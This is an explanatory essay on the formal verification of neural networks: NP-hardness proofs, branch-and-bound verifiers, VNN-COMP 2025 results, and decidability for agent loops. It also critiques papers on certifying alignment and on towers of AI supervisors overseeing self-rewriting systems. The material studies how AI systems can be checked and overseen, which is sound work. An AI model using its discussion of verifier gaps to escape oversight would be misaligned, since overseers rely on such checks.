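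z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½.

This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and negative for everything in between. Some input therefore gives y = 3 with every z equal to 0 if and only if the clauses can all be true together. A fast verifier for ReLU networks would solve 3-SAT quickly.

Guy Katz and colleagues had published a proof of this kind in 2017, but their version of z also allowed some values that were close to neither 0 nor 1. Sälzer and Lange fixed this error. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer of ReLUs and one output, and that it becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

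A violation has a short witness, the pattern of active ReLUs that produces it. Nobody knows of an equally short witness for the absence of violations, and most complexity theorists doubt that one always exists. Confirming that a network has no violations is therefore harder than confirming that it has one, just as it is harder to confirm that a program never halts than that it eventually does, although both questions about the network are decidable.

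### Bounding each layer

Verifiers avoid listing inputs by computing limits on what each layer can produce, much as an interval analyser does for a C program. Consider a network with inputs a and b between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = max(0, a - b)
h2 = max(0, b - a)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. It is true, because y is the distance between a and b, which is at most 1. A verifier that uses only intervals proceeds as follows:

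1. Both a − b and b − a lie in [−1, 1].
2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 lie in [0, 1].
3. Their sum y lies in [0, 2], so the verifier returns "unknown".

The intervals omit the fact that h1 and h2 are never both positive. The verifier can recover it by splitting the problem into two cases on one of the ReLUs. If a is at least b, then h2 is 0 and y is at most 1. If a is less than b, then h1 is 0 and y is again at most 1, so the two cases together prove the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs.

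This method is called branch and bound. The leading tools also use linear functions of the inputs as bounds, which lose less information than intervals, and compute these bounds for many cases at once on graphics processors. They need to split only on ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative in the region under study. Each split can double the number of cases, so the running time is still exponential in the worst case.

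### What the tools can certify

The main public test is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven tools did. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of the results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Holds | Violated | Unsettled |
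|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

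The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn, and the properties to be verified restrict that advice in given situations. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

For the image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the network labels a particular picture correctly even after any small change to its pixels. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by up to 1/255. Such a proof covers all the pictures that the allowed changes can produce from one photograph, but only those.

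The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every task on VGG16, the largest network in the table, but only 62.5% of those on the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. However, the tasks were not equally hard. Some VGG16 tasks changed only a single pixel, while the transformer set excluded tasks that a simple method could already verify.

The sentence classifiers are the closest of these to language models. A language model first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then labels it, for example by whether the writer is asking if they are talking to a robot. The property to prove is that the small network gives the same label everywhere in a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. About 60% of the boxes contained a point with the wrong label, though that point may not correspond to any real sentence.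 A proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings outside the box.

The verdicts can be wrong. One set of 50 tasks contained only false properties, with counterexamples that are hard to find. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed for small rounding differences, α,β-CROWN had refuted all 50, but NeuralSAT had certified 12 of them and CORA 18. (The α,β-CROWN team designed these tasks, so its perfect result is less impressive.) Some counterexamples violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another, because the machines round differently. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs on real hardware.

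Another tool, SobolBox, estimates a network's range of outputs from sample inputs and may return "holds" without a proof. Under the same rounding rule, the organisers penalised 437 of its answers in the main part of the competition and none of α,β-CROWN's. The organisers would eventually like every tool to supply a checkable proof with each "holds". The next competition was due to take place in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

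### From a network to an agent

A language model produces one token per pass, and software around it feeds each token back in. Whether undecidability applies depends on what that software allows:

| System | "Does it ever produce a forbidden output?" |
|---|---|
| one pass on an input of limited length | decidable |
| repeated passes with a fixed context window and no other memory | decidable |
| repeated passes with files that can grow without limit | undecidable in general |
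| the same, with a fixed limit on the total number of steps | decidable |

In the second case, the contents of the window determine what can happen next. A window of 100,000 tokens has about 10<sup>500,000</sup> possible contents, so a program could in principle explore them all. If the network can also read and write files, the number of possible states is no longer bounded. The network then acts as a Turing machine's table of rules and the files as its tape, as in the simulations by Lewandowski and colleagues. A tool that runs code has the same effect. Real storage is finite, but too large for an exhaustive search to be practical.

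A verifier can sometimes prove a claim about a loop, however. In the last row of the competition's results, a small network marks some states of a controlled machine as safe. The verifier checks that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that no single step leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. The marked states then form a closed set, as in the Busy Beaver project, so checking one step is enough to prove that an endless run starting in a marked state is safe. The method needs an accurate model of how the machine moves, and the examples describe its state with only two to six numbers. Nobody has a comparable description of the states that a coding agent may reach on the internet.

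### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can meet three demands together:

- **soundness:** it certifies no misaligned system;
- **completeness:** it certifies every aligned system;
- **tractability:** it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system.

The original version, from March 2026, had "generality" in place of completeness. A method can meet any two of the three demands of soundness, completeness and speed. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Bounding methods are sound and fast but often return no verdict. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but not sound.

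Agarwal's first theorem is already the whole trilemma, because it means that no procedure is sound, complete and tractable. For ReLU networks, the theorem follows from NP-hardness if P ≠ NP. For systems that can simulate any Turing machine, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that both results are established, and notes that only the NP-hardness result applies to deployed language models, because their fixed context windows and limited numerical precision prevent them from simulating every Turing machine.

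The second theorem, meant to be an independent obstacle, is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Agarwal's example is a family of systems, each with a threshold θ, that read a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that never tests an input there cannot tell them apart.

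The proof assumes that the verifier has access only to outputs on the inputs it tests. A verifier that reads the program can compare θ with 0.05 in one step, and this check is sound, complete and fast. Even a single test at x = 0.05 gives the right verdict on every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal avoids this when estimating how many aligned systems a verifier must miss by moving the boundary after the verifier has chosen its tests, so the verifier is not told which property to check.

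Agarwal claims that this obstacle would remain even if P equaled NP. Sälzer and Lange's result contradicts this for verifiers that read the weights. They prove that the ReLU problem is in NP, even with no restriction on the inputs. If P equaled NP, a fast, sound and complete verifier would therefore exist for properties that linear inequalities can describe.

An experiment in the paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 on a square of inputs. Interval bounds certified up to 49% of the square and were inconclusive on larger parts, which Agarwal presents as the gap the theorem predicts. But 32 ReLUs divide the input plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear in each. Checking every region would settle whether the output is at least 0.5 across the square, so the gap comes from using interval bounds.

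The second theorem is correct and important for testers who see only outputs, though Agarwal traces it to long-standing results in learning theory. Most evaluations of language models examine only outputs. OpenAI reported, for example, that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure as a test result but points out that it puts no limit on what the model does with other prompts. Whatever one thinks of the second theorem, Agarwal is right to recommend that every safety claim state which inputs it covers, what error rate it allows and which of the three demands it gives up.

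### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

Melo and colleagues proposed to avoid undecidability by building AI systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness does not help, and bases this objection on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no program can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations among them, such as computers and the cables that connect them.

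The proof again uses halting. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence describing a grid of times and tape cells that contains a complete run of M, from the start to a halt. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M halts, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which no program can do.

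Gumbau Mezquita concludes that one can check a system on any particular finite hardware, but that no algorithm can decide safety across all possible finite hardware. This is correct for arbitrary specifications and structures of every size, and it restates Trakhtenbrot's theorem. It is a weak objection to Melo and colleagues, however, because a developer has particular machines in mind, and any limit on the size of the hardware leaves finitely many cases. Even without a limit, some claims can be proved for every size, such as the claim that a finite stack of layers always finishes.

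The paper adds that safety on a single fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The argument assumes, without proof, that specifications for a self-improving system need a particular powerful logic. PSPACE-hardness is also a property of a family of questions, so one fixed specification on one fixed structure cannot have it. If P is not equal to PSPACE, some of these problems have no polynomial-time method. The paper states that they would then have no method faster than exponential, which does not follow.

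### Systems that rewrite themselves

For self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita considers a rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. The rule preserves safety for a program if the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide for which programs this happens, under three assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
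- A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- Some safe program has an unsafe successor.

The first assumption makes "the rule preserves safety here" a semantic property, and the other two make it non-trivial. Its undecidability then follows from Rice's theorem, as the paper acknowledges, so only the set-up is new.

The paper then draws a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe after the next rewrite. This does not follow, as the paper's example shows. In that example, "safe" means answering on every input, and the successor copies the old program on input 0 and never answers on any other. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so knowing that a program is safe is enough to know that it will not stay safe. The undecidable question in this example is whether the original program is safe.

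The stronger conclusion holds for some other rules. Let "safe" mean returning 0 on input 0, and let the successor return, on every input, whatever the old program returned on input 1. Consider a program that returns 0 on input 0 and, on any other input, runs some program A and then returns 0. This program is safe, and its successor is safe if and only if A halts.

The first assumption also fits neural networks badly. Two networks with different weights can give the same outputs on every input, yet the same further training may change them differently. Without the assumption, the theorem no longer covers such systems, but that does not make them easy to verify.

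Gumbau Mezquita also considers a tower of AI systems in which each supervises the one below, and argues that the top one always remains uncertified. The proof assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself and can run any program because, according to the paper, a weaker supervisor observes only a limited part of the system's behaviour and will miss violations elsewhere. Like Agarwal's second theorem, this reasoning does not account for supervisors that read the program or require a proof. A proof checker is short, never rewrites itself and can check claims about programs far more complicated than itself.

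### What makes networks different from ordinary code

None of these results shows that a particular network is impossible to certify. The same theorems apply to ordinary software, and people have still proved important properties of operating systems and messaging protocols. NP-hardness is also weaker than undecidability, and it describes the worst case. For VNN-COMP, Edoardo Manino built 100 networks by encoding random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, using a construction much like the one above. The verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA settled all 100.

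A more serious difficulty is that networks usually have no specification. People train a network to recognise cats because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Local robustness is a substitute with an exact definition, but proving it does not establish how the network will classify a new photograph. The properties are more useful where the task has rules of its own. For example, some networks in the competition predict where a database stores a record, and the property is that the prediction is never off by more than a given amount. A requirement such as "gives harmless advice" has no comparable definition that a verifier could check.

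A trained network also comes without the ranking functions and invariants that a programmer can supply for a loop, so the verifier has to work from the weights alone. The difficulty of verifying a network can depend as much on its form as on what it computes. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that a verifier may have to split on. Of 220 tasks, most of which used networks rewritten this way, α,β-CROWN settled 78% and the next best tool settled 35%.

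Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One method computes interval bounds during training and rewards the network for keeping them tight. This can reduce accuracy. The competition included two vision transformers. Their developers limited them to two or three layers, replaced one standard component with a simpler one, and trained them to resist small changes to the image. The two networks correctly label only about 60% of ordinary test images, although there are just ten categories.
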